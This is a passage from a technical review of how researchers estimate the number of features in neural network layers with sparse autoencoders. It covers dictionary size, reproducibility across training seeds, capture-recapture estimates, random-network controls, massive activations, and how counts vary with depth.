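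The conditions exclude some arrangements that networks are known to learn. Pairs of features that point in opposite directions were the first form of superposition to appear in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but they break the second condition because they cancel out. The three corner directions around a weekday circle break the third because they almost always occur together. In response to the evidence for curved features, Peng and colleagues show that a few atoms with correlated strengths can produce a curve, and that small sets of latents trace out the curves for dates and colors in the models they studied. Curves are therefore compatible with atoms, but this doesn't show which directions around a circle are the real atoms, and the rotating triangle suggests there may be no answer.

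### The search for atoms in trained models

A theorem about perfect dictionaries doesn't directly apply to SAEs, which are probably too small to hold every atom and reconstruct imperfectly. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the *recovery principle*. Suppose a dictionary has m latents, fewer than M, but the right number active, and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common. The dictionary recovers atom i if

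pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the list of recovered atoms lengthens, starting with the most common.

This guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows as m^(1−1/α), where m is the number of latents. For 131,072 latents and an α of 2, that is 362 atoms, ignoring constants. In simulations the researchers recovered far more. The guarantee also requires the combined frequency of the rare atoms to be very small. In the two Gemma SAEs that Michaud and colleagues measured, latent frequencies fell with exponents of only 0.57 and 0.74. If atom frequencies fell as slowly, the combined frequency of the rare atoms could be too large for the guarantee to cover even the most common ones.

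Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and counted two latents as a match if their directions overlapped by at least 0.7.

- *Larger dictionaries should keep the common atoms.* Of the latents in the dictionaries of 4,096, 72.6% in one model and 69.4% in the other had a match in every larger dictionary.
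- *Dictionaries trained on different data should share atoms.* SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the figure was at most 15%.
- *Large dictionaries should contain both parents and children.* On letter prefixes, cities and biological species, the two largest dictionaries did best on average at detecting both general and specific categories.

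The third result shows that general latents do not always disappear permanently as dictionaries grow. For example, the table shows how often each dictionary's best general latent for words starting with "a" was active on words with four particular beginnings.

| Dictionary size | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
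| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents had replaced the general "a" latent for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each contained part of the general "a" direction, as in absorption. The largest dictionary had the general latent again, along with a specific latent for each of the four beginnings.

Peng and colleagues compare merged latents to molecules made of atoms. If a dictionary has only one latent for a parent and two children, it learns a mixture of all three. With two latents, it learns one merged latent for each parent–child pair, and no latent is active for the whole family. With three, it can give the parent and each child its own latent. The third latent helps only if the strengths vary. In the earlier absorption example, every strength was 1, so merged latents already reconstructed everything.

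The return of the "a" latent may be due more to L0 than to dictionary size. The researchers had set L0 to 32 in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest, and the dip in the middle row disappeared when they gave the small dictionaries the larger L0. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that too low an L0 makes latents mix features. It could also explain why Chanin and colleagues couldn't eliminate absorption, since their test on published Gemma SAEs covered only two dictionary sizes, 16,000 and 65,000.

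On this account, each of the eleven San Francisco latents combines several features, including a shared one for the region, because Anthropic's training penalized activity too heavily to separate them. Latents with a shared component should overlap, and in Google's embedding model the typical overlap between letter-prefix latents fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 33,000 latents to 0.008 in the largest dictionary. Checking the San Francisco case would require training new SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, but the same test would work on any open model.

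These results are the best evidence so far that some features don't depend on dictionary size, but they are weaker evidence for a complete set of atoms. An overlap of 0.7 is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but it still leaves about half of one direction's squared length perpendicular to the other. About 30% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had no consistent match, and SAEs that differ only in their seed also disagree on many latents. The two embedding models' largest dictionaries shared only about 11,000 latents, or 8%, by a strict test of whether they responded to the same texts. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the residual stream of a language model or estimated M, which they describe as unknown and probably very large.

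### Counting neurons instead

A network's design fixes the number of neurons in each MLP layer, so if neurons are the right units, there is no dictionary size to choose. Cammarata's 90% estimate came from an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. In that audit, about another 7% of neuron poles had two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in another Qwen model had either a single kind of function or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Using their written descriptions of neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also report that some neurons are polysemantic.

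*Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalog of what Qwen3-8B writes when someone amplifies each of its neurons, lists 12,288 MLP neurons in each of the model's 36 layers. Each neuron has two poles, so a layer has 24,576 poles. If the percentages for the 32B model also apply here, about 22,100 poles have one job and 1,700 have two. Counting each job as one feature gives about 25,500 features per layer, plus several hundred unexplained poles. The dictionary of 34 million latents had more than 400 times as many alive latents, but it covered the residual stream of a different model.

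The count assumes that each neuron represents a different feature and that each feature has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. If the fact itself counts as a feature, it exists only as a combination of neurons, and there could be many more features than neurons.

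The level of detail also depends on the size of the network. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, except that here the size of the layer sets the level of detail. A count of neurons could be correct for one network without being a count of the concepts in the data.

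Neurons also give a very different estimate of how many features are active at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata on LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to limit the rise in prediction loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number across all layers rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At 21.5%, a layer with 12,288 neurons would use about 2,600 per token, whereas SAEs typically use a few hundred latents or fewer. Arora and colleagues found neurons to be as sparse as SAE latents, but they were looking for the circuits behind particular behaviors rather than trying to preserve predictions on all text.

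### Why a neuron count doesn't apply to the residual stream

Even a correct count for an MLP layer would not give the number of features in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. After 18 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, the stream can contain contributions from 221,184 MLP neurons, as well as from attention and the token embedding.

We can't count features by adding up these neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to a different layer, so neurons in different layers can write the same feature, and the total would count it more than once. The total would also leave out combinations of several neurons' outputs that later layers can read.

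Templeton and colleagues checked whether latents matched individual neurons by comparing a random sample of latents from their smallest dictionary with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

However, a low correlation doesn't rule out a close relationship. Suppose a neuron is active for anything to do with San Francisco, and eleven latents split those inputs equally. If the neuron and the latents are each either on or off and the topic is rare, the correlation between the neuron and each latent is about √(1/11), or 0.30, even though the latents together match the neuron perfectly. But Templeton and colleagues also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of latents and found almost no resemblance in meaning. Splitting can't explain that, so most of these latents were probably not pieces of single neurons.

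### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Further experiments could settle some of these disputes. The atomic theory predicts that if researchers raise both dictionary size and L0 on a residual stream, general latents will return and related latents will overlap less. If large dictionaries only recombine smaller units, as they seemed to in GPT-2, neither should happen. Experiments could also partly settle whether neurons mostly have one function. Templeton and colleagues compared random neurons and latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the neurons much harder to interpret, typically because they were active in several unrelated contexts. The recent results come from newer models and different methods, so a fair comparison would apply the same test to both neurons and latents. inneratom-ai plans a labeling study of the 90% claim.

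Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the measurements. According to Shone and Dunlap, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" to the output in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the evangelist John. The neuron could count as two features because unrelated inputs activate it, or as one because it writes the same thing in both settings. Similarly, the weekday circle could be counted as one feature, three directions or seven days, depending on whether a feature has to be a single direction.

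Definitions like these can change a count by a large factor. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, count a latent as "semantic" if it points to a coherent group of words in the model's vocabulary. Averaged across layers, 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents would contain about 4,000 features by this standard. The percentages depend on their cutoffs, which they set at the median of one layer. The latents that failed may still do something useful, such as directing attention to a particular token. Anyone who defines features by their role in the computation would count those too.

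The San Francisco example raises both kinds of question. Experiments could show whether the eleven latents share a component that a better dictionary would separate. If they do, the atomic theory would give perhaps twelve features, the shared component plus one specific to each latent. If the activations instead vary continuously from one part of the city to another, no experiment can determine where to divide one feature from the next, and the count depends on how much detail the researcher wants.

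## How reproducible the estimates are

Even if a layer has a definite number of features, a count based on an SAE can be wrong, because training may miss features, produce latents that match no feature, or find different latents each time. To measure these errors, researchers train SAEs on artificial data with known features, repeat the training with another seed, and apply the same methods to networks or dictionaries with random weights.

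### Recovering a known number of features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activation vectors from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of features in the data and how many were active at once.

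When all features were equally common, the type that keeps the 20 most active latents on each input recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these three picks the most active latents across a whole batch of inputs, and its latents overlapped by more than 0.8 with only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In a second version, the most common features occurred on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 316,000. The first type of SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, though each of the four types explained about 71% of the variance. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. If the SAEs had found features in order of frequency, recovering 8% would cover only those that occur on at least one input in 35, and recovering 43% would cover those that occur on at least about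 one in 1,100.

Counting latents would have given the right total for all of these dictionaries, provided no latents were dead, but only because the researchers had set the dictionary size to the true number of features.

Interference between features probably makes recovery harder in this test than in a language model. If active features have strength 1, the interference from 20 of them in 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45, compared with 0.16 for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. But the test leaves out correlations between features, which also make recovery harder.

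Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, is less crowded and includes correlations between features. On average, 34 of its 16,384 features are active at once, and many can occur only when a more general feature does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, so a perfect SAE would find a quarter of the features. They chose this size because they assume real dictionaries have fewer latents than a language model has features, which is an assumption about N.

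The benchmark pairs each of an SAE's latents with a different true feature and reports the average overlap, not the number of features recovered. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five types on this data and found averages between 0.56 and 0.79. Even the highest average guarantees only that at least 30% of the latents, about 1,200, overlap with their features by 0.7 or more. If fewer did, the average would be below 0.79 even if those latents matched perfectly.

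The latents were also imperfect detectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored them with F1, which reaches 1 only if a latent is active on every input that has its feature and on no others. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974, so the activation vectors contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

### Quality scores and true recovery

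On a real layer, researchers have to rely on indirect scores such as reconstruction error, which was a poor guide in *SynthSAEBench*. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract what each explains before choosing the next, had the lowest error but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs had lower error but worse matches, because the SAEs could use the added overlap to fit the vectors. Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the vectors on its own, had the best matches despite a high error.

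Chanin tested three other scores from SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks:

- **Sparse probing** measures how well a classifier can predict a property from a few latents.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** switches off the latents linked to one category and checks that classifiers for other categories still work.
- **Spurious correlation removal** trains a classifier on biased data and tests whether switching off the right latents removes the bias.

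The table shows the rank correlation of each score with the average overlap, for properties built from the synthetic features.

| Score | Latents used | Correlation with true match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | +0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | +0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |

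Only sparse probing performed well. Spurious correlation removal, at its usual setting of 10 latents, ranked a perfect dictionary built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. But sparse probing's accuracy on single features with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, including those with poor matches, so a near-perfect score doesn't mean that a dictionary is complete.

### Two runs on the same layer

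With a real layer, researchers can check whether a second run finds the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two runs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time making the overlaps as large as possible. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with an overlap of at least 0.7 in each.

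In an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. In an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. Some unshared latents were interpretable. For example, one Pythia run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but it had no counterpart in the other run.

The share of latents that two SAEs have in common depends on the training settings. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell when they added latents or let more of them be active, and rose with longer training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a latent as shared only if the overlap is above 0.9. In that paper, SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 19.8% after training on 200 million activation vectors, but less than 0.004% after many passes over only 12,288 distinct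 vectors. Two runs with the same starting weights but a different data order shared 30%, so the starting weights account for only part of the disagreement.

Researchers can estimate how often each latent reappears by comparing many training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. On average, a latent had a match in 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to this average. About 52% had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%.

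The latents that rarely reappeared were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Switching off four times as many of them damaged the reconstruction much less than switching off stable latents. They therefore affect a count of features more than they affect the model's predictions.

A latent can be stable without being correct. SAEs with an activation penalty were far more stable than SAEs with a fixed L0 of 64. At a similar L0, only 0.3% of the penalized SAEs' latents were in the rarely recurring group, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the fixed-L0 SAEs. A penalty can make runs agree by ruling out alternatives, including correct ones. It also favors absorption, so two runs could learn the same merged latents.

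Two latents with matching directions may still have different functions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether removing each one changes the model's output in the same way.

### How massive activations create unstable latents

Some of the disagreement comes from *massive activations*, which are enormous values that transformers often produce in a few dimensions at a few token positions. These values can put most of a layer's variance along one direction. In the middle layers of the ten language models studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

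One latent pointing in that direction could reconstruct it, but several tilted latents can do so equally well if their sideways parts cancel, as in the earlier example. When L0 is fixed, the SAE's loss depends only on the reconstruction error, so training doesn't favor the single latent. Each seed therefore produces a different set of tilted latents, which the researchers call *tiles*. They found 38 to 106 tiles per model, and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another run.

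Removing one tile damages the model's predictions because the remaining sideways parts no longer cancel. Tiles therefore rank highest when latents are sorted by how much their removal hurts predictions. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents in this ranking had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

The researchers correct for the dominant direction by subtracting it from every activation vector, training the SAE on what is left, and adding it back after reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the shared portion of the 50 most important latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, a small penalty on activation strength also raised the portion, from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error.

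The correction has little effect on a count because tiles make up about 1% of alive latents. Two runs still shared between 44% and 68% of the whole dictionary. Massive activations explain most of the disagreement about the most important latents, but most of the disagreement across the dictionary must have other causes.

However, they can seriously distort estimates based on reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A researcher who saw only the first figure might conclude that the dictionary was nearly complete. The distortion is much smaller in several published collections of SAEs, including OpenAI's for GPT-2, which rescale each activation vector first.

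### A capture-recapture estimate

Biologists use partial overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and release them. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, which puts the total at 500. In general,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of animals caught both times.

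If we treat each SAE as a sample of the layer's features, as in capture-recapture, and each latent as one feature, then two training runs with n latents each give an estimated total of n divided by the fraction of latents they share.

| Layer | Latents per run | Shared portion | Estimated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,072 | 30% | 437,000 |
| Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | 42% | 78,000 |
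| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 75% | 22,000 |

The formula assumes that every feature has the same chance of being found and that finding it in one run doesn't make it more likely to be found in the next. We can test this for Pythia-160M, because Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on that layer. If every latent had a 42% chance of a match in each other run, about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have no match in any of the eight others, but they found about 35%. The nine runs together therefore had about 103,000 latents without any match, more than the estimated total of 78,000.

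Unequal chances of being found can explain this. SAEs find common features in nearly every run, and these account for most of the overlap, so the formula underestimates the number of rare ones. Suppose every run finds the same core of features and fills the rest of its dictionary at random from a larger pool. The observed 42% and 35% fit a core of about 12,000 features and a pool of about 290,000, with each run finding 7% of the pool. The total would then be about 300,000, nearly four times the simple estimate.

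Even this total isn't an upper limit. Paulo and Belrose extrapolated how the share of unmatched latents would change with more runs, and found that a curve leveling off above zero fit better than one falling to zero. If some latents stay unmatched however many runs are added, the runs can't put an upper limit on the size of the pool.

The estimate can also be too high, because an unmatched latent may not be a new feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that in GPT-2, the latents that rarely reappeared in other runs still covered, as a group, nearly the same part of the activation space in each run. Different runs may therefore divide the same structure in different ways.

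The same researchers produced this effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of a match. If each run had 20 such latents, the formula would estimate that the plane contained 80 features instead of 20.

The estimate also can never be smaller than the dictionary, because two runs can't share more than all of their latents. If a layer had 5,000 features, two SAEs with 32,768 latents would still give an estimate of at least 32,768. Larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents, so doubling the dictionary more than doubles the estimate. Poor training also raises the estimate. For the SAEs trained on only 12,288 distinct vectors, the formula would give about 440 million features.

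### Random networks and nearly fixed directions

Another check is to apply the same methods to models in which training has produced no features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each of 100 latents from each SAE, then used the description to predict which tokens would activate the latent.

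In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and reconstruction quality was often similar. In a further control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared. The descriptions then worked little better than chance.

This suggests that the SAEs were picking up the identity of the tokens. A random network still gives each token a recognizable activation vector, and most tokens are rare, so an SAE can represent them well. Latents from random networks usually responded to only one or a few different tokens, which fits this explanation. Under the permissive definition of a feature used by Garg and colleagues, these are real features of the layer, because its activations carry them. But they come from the input, so a count that includes them doesn't measure only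 what the network learned.

Korznikov and colleagues used trained networks but restricted the SAE. In one control, each decoder direction had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In stricter controls, the decoder or encoder directions stayed exactly at their random values. On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160, the SAEs with nearly fixed directions scored close to ordinary ones:

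| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Nearly fixed decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A "nearly fixed" latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn far enough to overlap with that feature by 0.6 while keeping an overlap of 0.8 with its own starting direction. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so these latents could have learned a great deal. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58.

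However, 0.6 is below the 0.7 that most of the seed comparisons require for a match, so a dictionary could contain almost no features by that standard and still score nearly as well as an ordinary one. In the SAEs with fixed encoder directions, about 30% of latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. Counting such latents in a dictionary of 73,728 would give about 22,000 apparent features, each detected along a random direction.

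Because the scores are nearly equal, a large number of interpretable latents isn't evidence for an equally large number of learned features. Ordinary SAEs may still find some learned features, and trained and random networks may still have different numbers of features. Two dictionaries can have the same average score with different latents, and the researchers in both studies chose the dictionary size.

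Seed tests can detect a difference between trained and randomly initialized networks that these scores miss. Applying the method from the 96 GPT-2 runs to a randomly initialized GPT-2 produced a much smaller share of stable latents, although many latents still had accurate descriptions.

### How much each choice changes the result

The table gives one example for each choice that affects an SAE-based count. The examples come from different models, so multiplying the effects would not give a total error. The row on dead latents assumes a latent is active on one input in a million. It compares the 1-million-input test in *SynthSAEBench* with the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used.

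| Choice | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | from 1 million to 34 million latents, Claude 3 Sonnet | alive latents rise from about 1 million to 12 million |
| Sparsity setting | 3.5 times the penalty weight, Pythia-2.8B | alive latents rise from 84,000 to 188,000 |
| Training tokens | from 10 million to 10 billion, GPT-2 | latents that rarely recur fall, then level off at about 8% |
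| Dataset | different text collections, two embedding models | runs share only 26% to 59% of latents |
| Dead-latent rule | from 1 million to 10 million test inputs | the chance of counting the latent as dead falls from 37% to nearly zero |
| Seed | nine runs pooled instead of one, Pythia-160M | distinct latents rise from 33,000 to at least 125,000 |

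## Whether the number of features changes with depth

Many of the quantities described so far change from one layer of a network to the next, and it is tempting to conclude that the number of features changes too. That conclusion needs an argument with four premises:

1. An estimator gives different values at different layers.
2. It measures the same quantity at every layer.
3. Its bias is the same at every layer.
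4. The differences are larger than the variation between repeated runs.

An estimator that always found a tenth of the features would still give the right ratio between two layers. But if it finds a different fraction at each layer, its estimates can differ even when the layers have the same number of features. Suppose 20,000 SAE latents match features at an early layer and 24,000 do at a late one. If training finds half of the features at the early layer and 60% at the late one, both layers have 40,000 features.

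### Most dictionaries have the same size at every layer

Several teams have trained SAEs at every layer of a model. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained them on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. For each of these sites, they trained one SAE with 16,384 latents and another with 65,536 (2B) or 131,072 (9B). They report more than 30 million latents in total, but this number follows from the sizes they chose. These SAEs have 25 million latents combined, and six more SAEs with a million latents each add another 6 million.

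Later collections follow the same plan. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs trained at three sites per layer in two Qwen3 models. A collection for Llama-3.1-8B has 256 SAEs with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. The number of alive latents could still differ between layers if many latents died, but very few did in almost all of the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs. Each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 alive latents because the researchers gave each layer's SAE 65,536 latents.

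Researchers sometimes set dictionary sizes according to how they expect the number of features to change with depth. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), a study of an eight-layer language model, uses 2,688 latents for each of the first two layers and 4,480 for each of the last three, on the grounds that feature density increases with depth. A count of these latents would rise with depth regardless of how many features each layer represented.

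The largest dictionaries don't show whether the number of features changes with depth either, because each covers a single depth. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues trained theirs five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The two models and training methods also differ too much to compare. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of a million latents at three depths in each of two models, but again the size was the same at all three.

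### Twelve layers of GPT-2 under one setting

With the dictionary size fixed, layers can still differ in L0, reconstruction error and the share of latents that stay alive. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) reports all three for every layer. Each SAE had 24,576 latents and was trained with the same penalty weight on 300 million tokens. The last column gives the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, compared with 3.3 for the original model.

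| Layer | Alive latents | L0 | Reconstruction error | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 12.2 | 0.9% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 83.4% | 14.7 | 1.6% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 18.8 | 1.9% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 86.3% | 25.8 | 3.0% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 33.1 | 4.2% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 43.6 | 5.1% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 100% | 49.7 | 6.1% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 100% | 57.3 | 6.9% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 100% | 65.5 | 7.4% | 3.45 |
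| 9 | 100% | 71.1 | 8.0% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 100% | 53.8 | 8.9% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 100% | 59.2 | 6.7% | 3.57 |

From layer 0 to layer 9, L0 and the error both rise at every step. If these layers had the same trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, a higher L0 would have come with a lower error. The later layers must therefore be harder to reconstruct sparsely with a dictionary of this size. The trend partly reverses at layer 11, which has a lower L0 and a lower error than layer 9.

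The nearly sixfold rise in L0 from layer 0 to layer 9 is fairly good evidence of a change with depth, but not of a change in the number of features. L0 equals the number of alive latents multiplied by the average share of tokens on which each is active. At layer 0, about 19,700 latents were alive, each active on 0.06% of tokens on average. At layer 9, all 24,576 were alive, each active on 0.29%. The number of alive latents rose by only 25%, so most of the rise in L0 came from latents being active more often.

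Even the 25% is hard to interpret. Every latent was alive from layer 6 onward, so the count could not have risen further whatever those layers contained. The SAEs were also trained with a bug in the procedure meant to revive dead latents, and Bloom reports that a corrected version leaves fewer of them dead. The dead latents were all in the first six layers, so the correction might remove much of the difference.

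### Growing activations weaken the sparsity penalty

Activation vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth, so a fixed penalty has less effect in later layers. If every vector becomes ten times as long, the squared error in the SAE's loss grows 100-fold but the penalty grows only 10-fold. This is equivalent to training on the original vectors with a tenth of the penalty weight.

For example, suppose two layers represent the same three perpendicular features, with strengths of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 at the first layer and ten times those values at the second. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, a latent activates only for a feature whose strength is above λ/2, or 0.05. The first layer then has two active latents and the second has three, although both layers represent the same features.

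Bloom, who credits Georg Lang with the observation, says this effect would explain the rise in L0 across GPT-2. But it can't explain the rise in error, because a weaker penalty should lower the error. So the error column is better evidence of a real difference between layers than the L0 column is.

Lieberum and colleagues found that raw activation lengths varied by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. They rescaled the vectors at each site to a mean squared length of 1 so that a given penalty weight would be comparable across sites. They also trained SAEs with several sparsity levels at each layer and plotted the sparsity-fidelity frontiers, which changed smoothly through the network.

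SAEs with a fixed number of active latents avoid this problem, but the same setting can bias estimates differently at different layers. If 50 features are typically active at one layer and 200 at another, setting L0 to 50 at both suits only the first layer. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, many latents at the second layer would then be mixtures of features.

### One direction can create a peak in the middle

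Reconstruction error is also a problematic measure, because the massive activations described earlier put much of the variance along one direction that SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Pythia-160M this direction accounts for about 5% of the variance at the embedding, 93% in the middle of the network and 6% after the final normalization, the rescaling just before the model predicts the next token.

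These shares alone can make the middle layers look much easier to reconstruct. The table gives results for a hypothetical SAE that, at every depth, reconstructs the dominant direction perfectly and misses 15% of the remaining variance.

| Point in the network | Dominant direction's share | Error in the rest | Total variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5% | 15% | 85.8% |
| Middle | 93% | 15% | 99.0% |
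| After final normalization | 6% | 15% | 85.9% |

The model card of the *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* reports a similar profile. The suite covers all 30 layers of a small language model, with 18,432 latents and the same settings at each layer. The SAEs explained the most variance at layer 11 (98.9%) and the least at the last layer (87.3%), and no latents died. If SmolLM2's dominant direction had the same shares of variance as Pythia's, the error outside it would be about 16% at layer 11 and 14% at the last layer, so layer 11 would have the larger error. Without SmolLM2's own shares, the profile can't show which layer is harder to reconstruct.

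The same correction doesn't seem to apply to GPT-2. The dominant direction holds 97% of the variance in the middle of that model, so an error of 6.1% at layer 6 would be about twice the variance in all the other directions combined. An SAE with that much error would be useless, so the way Bloom collected or scored the vectors probably reduced the dominant direction's effect.

Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes removes the problem. It lowers the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. Lieberum and colleagues left out the special token that starts each text, and the *Qwen-Scope* team removed unusually long vectors. In Gemma Scope 2, a later collection, the error outside the dominant direction was still about 2.1 times the total error. Comparing layers requires measuring the error outside this direction at each one.

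### Other layer profiles at fixed sparsity

Other models have different profiles. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The SAE at each of its 18 layers had 4,608 latents and an L0 of 32. The variance explained by the SAEs peaked at about 85% in layers 3 and 4, then generally declined to 76.8% at the last layer, apart from a brief recovery at layers 10 and 11.

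The paper interprets the decline as later layers becoming more distributed and harder to compress with a dictionary of fixed size, which is more cautious than concluding that they have more features. The SAEs may also have had too little data. Each was trained on a sample of 1 million positions, or about 217 per latent, compared with the 1,250 distinct vectors per latent that Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest for Llama. If SAEs need more data for later layers than for early ones, undertraining would produce the same decline.

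In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on Pythia models generally performed worse at intermediate layers than at early and late ones. They used the same settings at every layer, including 64 latents per dimension and an L0 of 32. They trained the SAEs in pairs, one on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output, with an extra penalty that encouraged each output latent to depend on only a few input latents.

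Intermediate layers may simply have more features than the dictionary can hold, but Farnik and colleagues suspect that the settings need tuning for each layer. One reason to agree with them is the extra penalty, which they gave a weight of 1 at every layer, though 0.5 worked best in their tests on a single layer of Pythia-410M. Increasing the weight too far worsened the reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE. If the penalty has more effect in intermediate layers, the SAEs there would do worse even if every layer had the same number of features.

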